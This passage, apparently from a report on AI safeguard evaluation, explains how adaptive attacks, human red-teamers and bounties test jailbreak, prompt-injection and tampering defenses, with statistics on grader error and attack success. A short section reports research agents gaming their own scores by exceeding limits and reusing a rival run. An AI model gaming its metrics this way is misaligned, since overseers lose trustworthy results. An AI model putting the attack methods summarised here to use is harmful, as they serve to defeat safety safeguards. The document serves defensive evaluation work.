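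Several of these defenses had looked excellent against static attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with a success rate above 50% against each.

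The success rates in the table are not a ranking of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original test, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ, and they caution that the figures are not necessarily comparable. They also left out defenses that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text usually can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, but these defenses suit only some tasks.

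Tests should also report how often the attack succeeds against the undefended model. Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A defense tested on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have got a perfect score even if it did nothing.

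In the same comparison, adding Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness fits the Gemini result much better than the GPT-5 Mini result. The researchers believe a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

### Tuning the attack

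An attack's published settings may be badly suited to a new target. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed attack algorithms, compared more than 30 existing methods that resemble GCG. Automatic tuning alone cut the strongest method's error from 3.78 to 1.70 on the targets used for tuning. The improvement was smaller on fresh targets, from 4.02 to 2.45.

The tester therefore needs one set of requests for tuning and another for measuring success, because the attack that best fits the tuning requests may not work best on new ones. In another experiment, the best existing method reduced its error on a single training request almost to zero but succeeded on only 48% of 40 new requests. One of the agents' methods fitted the training request less closely but succeeded on 80% of the new ones.

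### Faults in the test

A low success rate can mean the defense is strong or the test is weak. The following signs point to a weak test.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with no limit on inputs or effort stays below 100% | The search is stuck or has the wrong objective | Read the failures, then change the objective, optimizer or starting point |
| Results change with the random seed | The attack is unstable, or there were too few runs | Use more seeds and report the attacker's best run as well as the spread |
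| The tester takes one answer per request | Requests that succeed only occasionally look safe | Take many answers and report success by number of tries |
| Success does not rise with the budget | The search has stopped making progress | Restart it independently, improve its score or switch to another kind of attack |
| Nobody has checked the grader | Its mistakes may be larger than the effect under test | Read samples of the answers it flagged and those it passed |
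| The attack also fails on the undefended model | The attack is too weak to measure anything | Get it working there first |

The 100% rule is most reliable when attackers can choose any input embeddings, as in Schwinn and Geisler's re-test of circuit breakers. It applies less strictly to typed text, where no search can try every prompt, and it can't apply to knowledge the model never had.

Random variation misled TAR's developers, whose original test missed attacks that succeeded with other random seeds. Results from the search by Nasr and colleagues also varied a lot between runs, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They ran it only once per scenario and think that several independent runs would help considerably. When a search stops improving, it may therefore have reached the limit of only one run of one method, and an attacker who starts again could do much better.

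### How graders err

A grader that flags harmless answers makes the attack look stronger, and a grader that misses harmful ones makes the defense look stronger. Suppose a grader flags a share $q$ of all answers. If people find that a share $p$ of the flagged answers are really harmful, and a share $m$ of the unflagged answers are harmful too, the true rate is

$$a = qp + (1-q)m.$$

Suppose a grader flags 40 of 1,000 answers as harmful, but only 30 of them are. If 5% of the other 960 are also harmful, the grader missed 48, and the true rate is 7.8%, nearly twice the reported 4%. A developer who checks only the flagged answers would instead lower the figure to 3%. When the reported attack success rate is low, checking the unflagged answers matters most, although it is tedious.

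False alarms matter more when an attack makes many tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 tries at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept the answers that one automatic grader flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack, which makes many tries, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

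Four other graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They would probably do better on a typical set of answers, because this sample included only answers that a first grader had judged harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that are easy to grade. The study also provides little evidence about how often graders miss harmful answers, since nobody labeled the answers that the first grader had judged harmless.

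Using several graders did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a grader's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. The tester should choose the model and the wording before seeing any results. The final score should come from a different grader than the one that guided the attack, because a search can find ways to raise its own grader's score without breaking the defense. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker found that repeating a word many times made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score without testing the defense. They recommend scores that closely match real success, and they checked every attack by hand.

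Reviewers should check the grader's verdicts by hand for each combination of attack and defense, because a grader can be accurate on one and poor on another. They should see the original request and the answer, but not which defense was in use. Before they start, they should have a written rule for scoring partial answers. At least some answers should be read by two reviewers, to measure how often they disagree. If the attack produced few successes, reviewers should read all of them, along with a random sample of the failures.

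*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several answers that the grader flags as harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the grader's errors are independent, ten flagged answers contain at least one harmful one about 92% of the time. But graders often make the same mistake repeatedly on the same request, so it is safer to read the ten answers than to assume that at least one is harmful.

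### What people find

After the automated attacks, people should try to break the defense. The best-known evidence for this is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author had also led the work on RMU. The team hired experienced testers to attack four defenses, all built on Llama 3, through an ordinary chat interface. The testers could send several messages in a conversation, but they could not see the model's internals or supply the start of an answer. Up to three testers tried each request independently, with at most 30 minutes each.

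The table shows success rates in percent on 240 HarmBench requests. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to resist disturbances to its internal representations. DeRTa trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
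| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, so they are not directly comparable with the human figure. Still, Cygnet had appeared stronger than circuit breakers alone under automated attacks, yet people broke it more often, so automated results may not even rank defenses correctly.

The six automated attacks used default settings and a single message, while 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one. The gap between human and automated attacks may therefore reflect longer conversations or poor tuning of the automated attacks, as well as human skill. In this experiment, GCG succeeded on only 2.9% of requests against circuit breakers, far below the rates that better-designed automated attacks later reached.

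Grading errors can't explain the gap between human and automated attacks. Li and colleagues counted a human attack as successful only if a reviewer and GPT-4o both agreed. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted, so the human figures are probably a little low. In the sample of automated attacks that people checked, GPT-4o missed no harmful answers but flagged many partial or irrelevant ones as harmful. The team published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material.

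The testers also spent 240 hours on a Llama 3 model that the team had treated with RMU. With black-box access and no expertise in biosecurity, they recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 open-ended biology questions than all six automated attacks combined. The claim that RMU resists black-box attackers had mostly held up against simple prompts, but this result weakens it, at least for this version of the model.

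Nasr and colleagues compared their search with human participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants succeeded in 100%, but this counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed over 99% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A single run of the search was therefore roughly as good as one strong participant.

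The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defense. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one undefended Gemini model and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text can't plausibly make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they attacked. The rate rises when people resubmit prompts that work and falls when beginners send many that don't. It is more useful to report which scenarios anyone broke, and how much time and how many queries that took.

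Participants in the competition also did not know whether a defense was present. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defense works, so their competition may understate what informed testers could do.

### Whether the attackers are too strong

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have ample computing power. A developer may object that few real attackers have a cluster of processors, the defense's source code and hundreds of contestants helping them. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, but they argue that a defense that can be broken with a day of work on ordinary hardware doesn't have that kind of security.

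Many of the successful attacks also took little effort. In the AgentDojo tests, the typical successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model. Li and colleagues' testers were experienced but had only the access a chatbot customer has, and their average successful jailbreak on HarmBench took between 13 and 17 minutes. A criminal who wants one particular answer could spend far longer than half an hour trying to get it.

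The objection is stronger when a developer claims only to have made attacks more difficult. Neither study tested account bans or limits on the number of queries, which might stop an attacker long before a search finishes. A developer who makes this weaker claim should measure the effort attacks require, by reporting how the success rate changes with the queries, hours and money spent. An overall success rate doesn't measure that effort. People broke DeRTa far more often than circuit breakers, but successful attacks took a similar time on average, 12.6 minutes for DeRTa and 13.9 for circuit breakers.

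### What research agents have changed

An expert used to do most of the work in an adaptive test, studying each defense and writing an attack for it. In early 2025, AI agents could do little of this work on real code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) reported that one agent broke 75% of image-classifier defenses rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in their original code. Even giving the models a published attack on the defense did not help much.

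By 2026 agents could improve on published attacks. In *Claudini*, an agent received a library of existing attacks, their results and a scoring program, and it proposed, wrote and tested new versions on its own. Its best method against an open OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe succeeded on 80% of new requests. Other methods that agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, while the best tuned older method succeeded 82% of the time.

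*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of agent, which rewrote its prompts over hundreds of rounds based on the defended model's responses. It sent more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups meant to protect secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defense that did not fail checked each response with ordinary program code before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This approach is better suited to protecting secrets that a developer can list in advance than to blocking harmful advice, which can take endless forms.

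Agents have therefore replaced much of the expert's labor with computing time, though *Claudini* doesn't report what its experiments cost. The paper argues that any new defense should at least survive attacks by research agents. That seems reasonable for defenses whose weights are available, since the method needs gradients. The agents mostly recombined known ideas and did far worse without the library, so they may miss a weakness that requires a new kind of attack.

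These agents also need supervision. When one agent stopped finding real improvements, it began to game its score by making the attack text longer than allowed and trying random seeds until one happened to score well. Its reported error fell sharply, but the attack did no better on new requests. Another agent noticed a rival run on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the agent and restarted it from an earlier point.

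## Who should attack a new defense, and whether before or after publication

A defense's developers can attack it themselves, invite outsiders to try, or publish it and let anyone attack. Most do more than one of these. Deciding how much of the testing has to happen before release is harder, and depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Developers who attack their own work

Developers know where their defense is weakest, already have the code running, and can fix a flaw before anyone relies on it. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their own defense, TAR, while developing it. They chose many of their test attacks early in the project and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions.

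Improving a defense after an attack breaks an early version is good engineering, but it makes the final score harder to interpret. The developers knew about that attack while they improved the method, so a good result against it is weaker evidence of how the defense would handle an unfamiliar one. The most informative results come from attacks that nobody on the team had tried until the defense was final.

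Developers also benefit from a low attack success rate, which can bias their tests even when they are honest. They are more likely to look for a bug after a disappointing result than after the one they hoped for. TAR's developers, for example, had little reason to look for the random-seed fault that made their defense look stronger.

Large companies also have the advantage of money when attacking their own models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Mild tuning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero, with no loss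 of general ability.

OpenAI therefore assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, and measured what they would gain. On the company's own tests, the fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. On biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to what open models already offered.

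Few outsiders could have paid for that experiment, but the company that wanted to release the model also chose the attacks and the comparisons. It weakened its own case for release by not fine-tuning the rival open models in the same way, because it probably underestimated how dangerous they already were.

### Invited outsiders

Outsiders have less reason than the developer to hope that a defense survives. If they attack it before release, the developer can repair it before any customer depends on it. In its May 2025 bounty, Anthropic gave researchers access to classifiers it had not yet deployed. It restricted the program to invited participants so that it could respond to submissions promptly, and it asked applicants for experience in attacking models.

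Such programs are necessarily small, and the company running one decides who takes part, which questions they try to make the model answer, and what counts as success. A larger crowd can also find attacks that bounty participants miss. Nobody produced a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first bounty, but someone did in the public demo of a later version.

Companies can give invited testers deeper access than the public has, including gradients or a version of the model without safeguards, but someone could steal or leak what the testers receive. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to work out how companies could grant this access securely.

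Consulting outsiders about a defense is a much weaker test than having them attack it. In the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five researchers, including Xiangyu Qi and Nicholas Carlini, for useful discussions. All five also co-wrote the critique that showed TAR's protection was unreliable. The revised paper cites that critique, so the discussions may have come after the first version, and they don't show that the critics had approved the defense. Even an early conversation would probably not have exposed the seed fault, which came to light only after Qi and colleagues reran the attacks. A reader who sees well-known attackers in a paper's acknowledgments should check whether they ran any attacks on the defense, and which ones.

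### Publication as a test

When developers publish a defense with its code and trained models, people they would never have thought to invite can attack it. Schwinn and Geisler thank the circuit-breaker developers for providing both, which they say made an outside test considerably easier, and for helping with the evaluation. The release also made it easy for others to check that the attack had broken the defense.

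A closed defense may go unbroken only because nobody can examine it, just as nobody could check JBShield's adaptive test without its code. The defense may work well, but the lack of a published break is hardly evidence that it does.

Public testing has drawbacks too. Schwinn and Geisler point out that researchers spend a lot of time correcting faulty evaluations, and that users may meanwhile rely on inadequate protection. They add that the problem is worse with language models, because testing them costs more and failures could do more harm.

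Developers can reduce these drawbacks by releasing the models on the same day as the paper, not weeks later as with circuit breakers. They can also call a result provisional until someone else has tried to reproduce it, which slightly weakens the claim in the abstract but doesn't require changing the method.

### What a mistake costs

A rough calculation shows how much the type of release matters. Let $q$ be the probability that a serious weakness remains in the defense, $h$ the harm done per week while attackers can exploit it, and $T$ the number of weeks before they no longer can. The expected harm is

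$$L = q\,h\,T.$$

Suppose another month of testing would reduce $q$ from 40% to 20%. For a filter on a hosted model that the company can patch within three weeks, the extra month prevents $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ weeks' worth of harm on average. For a safeguard in published weights, if the model stays useful to attackers for two years, the same month prevents $0.2 \times 104$, or about 21 weeks' worth. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also give a larger benefit for published weights, so a delay that seems excessive for a filter can be well worth it for weights.

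The formula makes hosted models look safer than they are. A company has to notice an attack before it can patch the flaw, and a discreet attacker may go unnoticed for months. A patch also can't take back instructions someone has already copied. With biological weapons, one leaked answer could matter more than how long the flaw stays open afterward, so a filter against that kind of harm needs serious outside testing before launch, even though the company can replace it later.

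At the other extreme, the developers of a research prototype that nobody relies on can reasonably let the public do much of the testing, particularly if they built it on a model that is already available. Anyone who breaks TAR on Llama-3 gets roughly the original Llama-3, which they could have downloaded anyway. A company that adopts the method to justify releasing a new and more dangerous model can use the public tests of the prototype to decide which attacks to try first, but it still has to run them on its own model before releasing the weights.

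A company can also release a model in stages, first hosting it and publishing the weights later. That gives outsiders time to look for jailbreaks while the company can still respond. But a hosted release does little to test resistance to fine-tuning, because customers normally can't change the model's weights freely. The company has to give some testers the weights, or let them run training on its own machines, to test that resistance.

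### Whether a breakable defense can succeed

People who agree on the test results may still disagree about whether a defense worked. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument starts from the effort testers need to evade the safeguards, then estimates how far that effort would slow down people who want to misuse the model. On this view, a filter that takes an expert 100 hours to defeat is of some use.

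Researchers who develop attacks, such as Nasr and colleagues, tend to be less impressed by a defense that only makes attacks harder, especially when the effort required is only a day's work. Developers who claimed robustness can also switch to this lower standard after their defense is broken, so those who want credit for making attacks harder should say so from the start.

The disagreement turns largely on whether every attacker has to pay the cost. If finding a method takes $F$ hours, using it takes $m$ hours, and $n$ people share it, the average effort per person is

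$$\frac{F}{n}+m.$$

If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and one hour to use, a lone attacker needs 101 hours. If 500 people share the method, the average falls to 1.2 hours each. A company that hosts its model can raise that average again by patching the weakness, which forces somebody to spend another 100 hours. If the weights are published, one person can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for everyone. Wallace and colleagues note that such "uncensored" versions of many open models are already available. Making attacks take longer is therefore a sensible goal for a filter that its owner keeps updating, but a much weaker one for a safeguard in downloadable weights.

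The goal of testing also affects who should attack a defense. To measure the effort needed to break it, testers have to record their hours and queries, including those spent on failed attempts. Paid teams and organized contests can do this. People who attack a published defense in their spare time mostly report successes and seldom say how long they took, so public testing is a good way to find out whether a defense can be broken but a poor way to measure the effort required.

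### What public bodies ask for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps. A developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. It should then describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this justifies the claim that they work. The institute advises sharing that justification with third parties for critique, and possibly publishing a redacted version.

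Outsiders have a part in gathering the evidence, but the guidance doesn't specify whether they collect it themselves, for instance through a bounty, or assess what the developer has collected. Assessing the developer's evidence is a much weaker check. A reviewer of the original TAR results would have seen a long list of attacks and a low average, with no sign that other seeds produced different results. The AI Security Institute is also modest about its own role, and considers the science of evaluation too immature to certify a system as safe.

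The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, released in July 2025, offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking the release strategy into account. A safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model could thus be inadequate for one whose weights are published. The chapter doesn't specify what success rate or number of hours would be sufficient.

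It does set out who should test a model and on what terms, both before and after release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | The company's own team and qualified independent evaluators | An adequate number of independent evaluators |
| Access | Gradients, internal activations and the least protected version, where appropriate | The most capable released version and the least protected one, free of charge |
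| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No period stated |
| Testers' prompts and results | No storage or analysis without the testers' permission | Use only for assessing and reducing risk, and no training on them without permission |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control over their findings, within confidentiality duties | The company can normally delay it by at most 30 business days |

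The limits on using testers' prompts matter because a company that trained its filter on those prompts could block them all and report the problem solved, even though slightly different prompts still worked.

The final version of the European Union's General Purpose AI Code of Practice requires independent evaluation, but a company can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that drafters had discussed dropping the requirement, and slightly overstates the final version by calling independent evaluation mandatory.

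It can also skip them for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. This second exception could be a problem for safeguards in particular. It requires, among other things, that no known difference in safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk. A company that replaced an old filter with one it believed to be better might qualify, even though no outsider had attacked the new filter.

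The code also has a narrow reach. Signing is voluntary, though CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may shape expectations elsewhere. While drafting the chapter, its chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations it covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, access to models or recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall can stop a company from offering published weights but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

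### What companies and reviewers ask for

Companies' own frameworks leave more to the companies' judgment. Anthropic ran its May 2025 bounty partly to meet the deployment standard for more dangerous models in its then-current Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and Wallace and colleagues describe the release decision under it as a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and available safeguards. Their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss but did not settle it. An outsider can check whether a company ran the tests it describes, but would find it harder to check whether a different result would have stopped the release.

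Most of the defenses other researchers broke between 2023 and 2025 came from research papers, which neither the EU code nor these frameworks cover. The main check on papers is peer review. All nine image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined had passed review at the same conference. Reviewers can ask for adaptive attacks, code and a precise threat model, as the guides from image research recommend, but they rarely have the time or computing power to attack a defense themselves, so acceptance mainly shows that they found the described tests convincing.

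### Who pays for attacks

A bounty pays only for success, which keeps the company's costs down and puts the risk on the attacker. Suppose a skilled researcher thinks 40 hours of work would give a 5% chance at $25,000, the maximum prize in Anthropic's 2025 program. The expected pay is $1,250, or about $31 an hour, which is probably less than the researcher could earn elsewhere. People who take part anyway may be motivated by curiosity or reputation, or may overestimate their chances. If nobody wins the bounty, the defense may be strong, or the best attackers may have had better-paid work. Paying testers by the hour avoids this ambiguity and also gives the company a record of the failed attempts.

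Public money supports some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own testers, and its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, pays for research on how to test resistance to misuse, according to the trade association techUK (2025). Academic attackers such as Schwinn and Geisler depend on their posts at the Technical University of Munich. Companies also fund research on the rules of testing. Google supported the study by Hurel and colleagues on how outsiders should get access to models like Google's. Hurel and colleagues state that the study's views are not necessarily Google's. No developer should be the only source of money for such work, though Google's funding doesn't discredit this study.

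Attackers also need protection from the companies they test, which can ban accounts or threaten legal action over behavior that a good test requires. The EU code rules out legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data.

In return, the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. This practice comes from software security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes after the developer has had time to fix it. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting it to AI safeguards.

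The code's delay of thirty business days suits filters better than weights, because a company can often improve a classifier in about six weeks. If the flaw is in published weights, the copies already downloaded can't be fixed, and the wait only keeps people uninformed for longer. The code also allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, for instance if disclosure would materially increase the risk, and that reason might apply indefinitely to a flaw that can't be fixed.

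### Correcting a claim that failed

Retraction is a poor remedy for most broken defenses. Journals and conferences usually retract papers over misconduct or serious errors, and a robustness claim can fail even when every number in the paper is right. The circuit-breaker developers, for instance, measured the GCG attack correctly, but their results did not support their broad conclusion about attacks nobody had tried.

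So corrections mostly depend on the authors' goodwill. Tamirisa and colleagues did correct their paper, but the revised abstract doesn't mention the stronger claim it replaced, and the introduction still describes "strong robustness against a wide variety of tampering attacks". Someone who read the first version and glanced at the second could easily miss the change. A dated note at the top of the paper and beside the downloadable models would prevent that.

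The EU code has a better rule, which requires the few companies it covers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and to keep that report up to date. Researchers could do the same when they first make a claim. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, could have written that they would withdraw their claim if any 1,000-step attack within their threat model brought biology accuracy back above 60%. Qi and colleagues' re-test would then have settled the matter by a standard both sides had accepted in advance.

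## How much testing supports which claim

Testing can show that a defense can fail, since one successful attack proves it, but can't show that the defense will never fail, because nobody can list every prompt, every way of retraining a model or every idea an attacker might have. Failed attacks can support a narrower claim about how often attacks of a certain kind succeed or how much work a successful attack takes.

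### What a run of failures can support

Suppose each try at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

A tester who tries once will almost certainly see the defense hold, while an attacker who tries 100 times will probably get through.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean test result is worth. If $n$ independent tries all fail, the highest success rate per try that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

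$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An attacker who then makes $m$ tries of the same kind could succeed with a probability as high as $1-0.05^{m/n}$. The table shows this bound for $m = 100$.

| Failed tries in the test | Highest plausible success rate per try | Attacker's highest plausible chance in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% |

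A test with only as many tries as the attacker will make is weak evidence that the attacker will fail. To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many tries as the attacker will make, all of them failed. That is practical if the company cuts customers off after 20 suspicious requests. It is much less practical against an automated search like the one the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's classifiers, which used 660,000 queries. Testing against an attack of that size would take about 39 million failed tries.

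A clean result also matters less if the test was unlikely to find anything. The failure rate among image-classifier defenses suggested a three-in-four chance that a new defense has a serious weakness. If a test would find such a weakness with probability $d$ and finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

$$\frac{0.75\,(1-d)}{0.75\,(1-d)+0.25}.$$

If a defense withstands a set of old jailbreaks that would expose one weak defense in ten, the chance that it is weak falls only from 75% to 73%. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues broke 69% of the scenarios that people had shown to be breakable. A clean result from a test that good would lower the chance to 48%, and one from a test that catches 95% of weaknesses would lower it to 13%. Testers can roughly estimate their own $d$ by attacking a few defenses known to be broken, without looking up how others broke them.

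### Tries that overlap and tries that learn

Real tries are rarely independent. Kuo and colleagues searched 96 attack configurations, each of which edits a single layer, and measured how success against SEAM grew as the attacker tried more of them. The table shows success rates in percent on the BeaverTails requests. The middle row is calculated by assuming that each try has an independent 4% chance of success.

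| Configurations tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 4 | 16 | 26 | 39 | 73 |
| If tries were independent | 4 | 18 | 34 | 56 | 98 |
| Best ones on a separate set of requests | 58 | 69 | 70 | 72 | 73 |

When configurations were chosen at random, the success rate rose more slowly as more were tried than it would have if their results were independent. Attacks probably succeeded on some requests with many configurations and on others with none, and edits to neighboring layers may have similar effects. Even so, a tester who tried one random configuration would have reported a success rate of 4%, barely above the 2% that SEAM allowed with no attack, while the full search reached 73%.

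The last row matters more for a realistic attacker, who can practice on other requests first. One well-chosen configuration worked on a larger share of requests (58%) than 20 random ones did. On the HarmBench requests, however, the configuration that had done best on the practice requests succeeded only 8% of the time, while the best five together reached 90%. A tester should therefore include several promising attacks in the final test.

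Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than we would predict by treating each attempt as independent. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had language models attack each other in 21 simulated office and service tasks. The defending model carried out the task, such as assessing a vendor or sorting support tickets. The attacking model controlled one part of the input, for example a questionnaire answer, and tried to make the defender break a rule. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender began each round with no memory of the others.

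Three models took each role, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

In a single-round test, all three models would have looked nearly perfect. Attack success was still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing, so the rates in the last row are not maximums. The figures here come from the full paper, which gives 7.9% to 16.8% after 15 rounds. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%.

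Attackers won 11.4% of contests by round 15. They would have won about 5% if every round had the same 0.3% chance of success as the first. This comparison is weak because the 0.3% comes from only three successes, but a separate experiment tested the effect of learning directly. On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none of 36. Both groups were limited to 15 attempts per contest.

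The attackers without a memory made 540 attempts and failed every time. If those attempts were independent, the failures would imply at most an 8% chance of success in a new contest, but attackers with a memory won 13 contests, or 36%. The failures were almost no evidence about how an attacker who adapts would do. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a large difference, 11 wins against none.

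Testing with one attacker may also miss what another would find. For each defending model, Jain and colleagues counted the distinct inputs that had won a contest. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best one alone. They also had three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than different approaches.

Even a count of zero can depend on the scoring rule. In one task, the defender had to keep details of a vendor assessment confidential. The main check, which covered only one field of the answer, found no successful attacks in 45 contests. A broader check, which searched the whole answer for the protected text, found 24. Some of the extra detections across the benchmark came from the defender repeating text the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule without revealing anything new. Neither count is clearly right, so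 anyone reporting zero successful attacks should also report the count under a broader check.

### What the bounty and the demo imply together

In the two public tests of Anthropic's classifiers, none of the 183 active participants in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, while one of the 339 participants who passed at least one level of the demo did. This difference could easily arise by chance even if the two systems were equally strong.

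Suppose 1 person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak. The chance that 183 testers include nobody who can is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{339}\Big)^{183}\approx 0.58.$$

The bounty would then have come up empty more often than not. For a 95% chance of including at least one person who can find a universal jailbreak, the number of testers would have to be

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/339)}\approx 1{,}014.$$

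The figure of about 1,000 is very uncertain because it relies on a rate estimated from one success. At 95% confidence, the demo is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 1 person in 61 to 1 in 13,000, so the number of testers needed could be anywhere from 180 to 40,000. That number also depends on what counts as a success. If the method that Anthropic called borderline also counts, the chance of an empty bounty falls from 58% to 34%. If all four participants who passed every level count, it falls to 11%.

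The calculation assumes that the people in both tests were equally skilled, but they may not have been, since Anthropic invited experienced people to the bounty and opened the demo to everyone. The 339 are also a selected group out of the nearly 14,000 people who tried the demo. Skill probably varies widely among testers too, so adding a thousand ordinary ones could help less than adding two excellent ones. According to Anthropic, the winning "participant" was a team of two.

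People also spent different amounts of time testing, so the comparison can be made in hours instead. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours of testing would have about a 44% chance of finding nothing, and 4,720 hours, the higher estimate for the bounty, would have a 28% chance. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require roughly 11,000 hours. These figures all suggest that the bounty could have missed a weakness like the one found in the demo, though none of them is the correct one.

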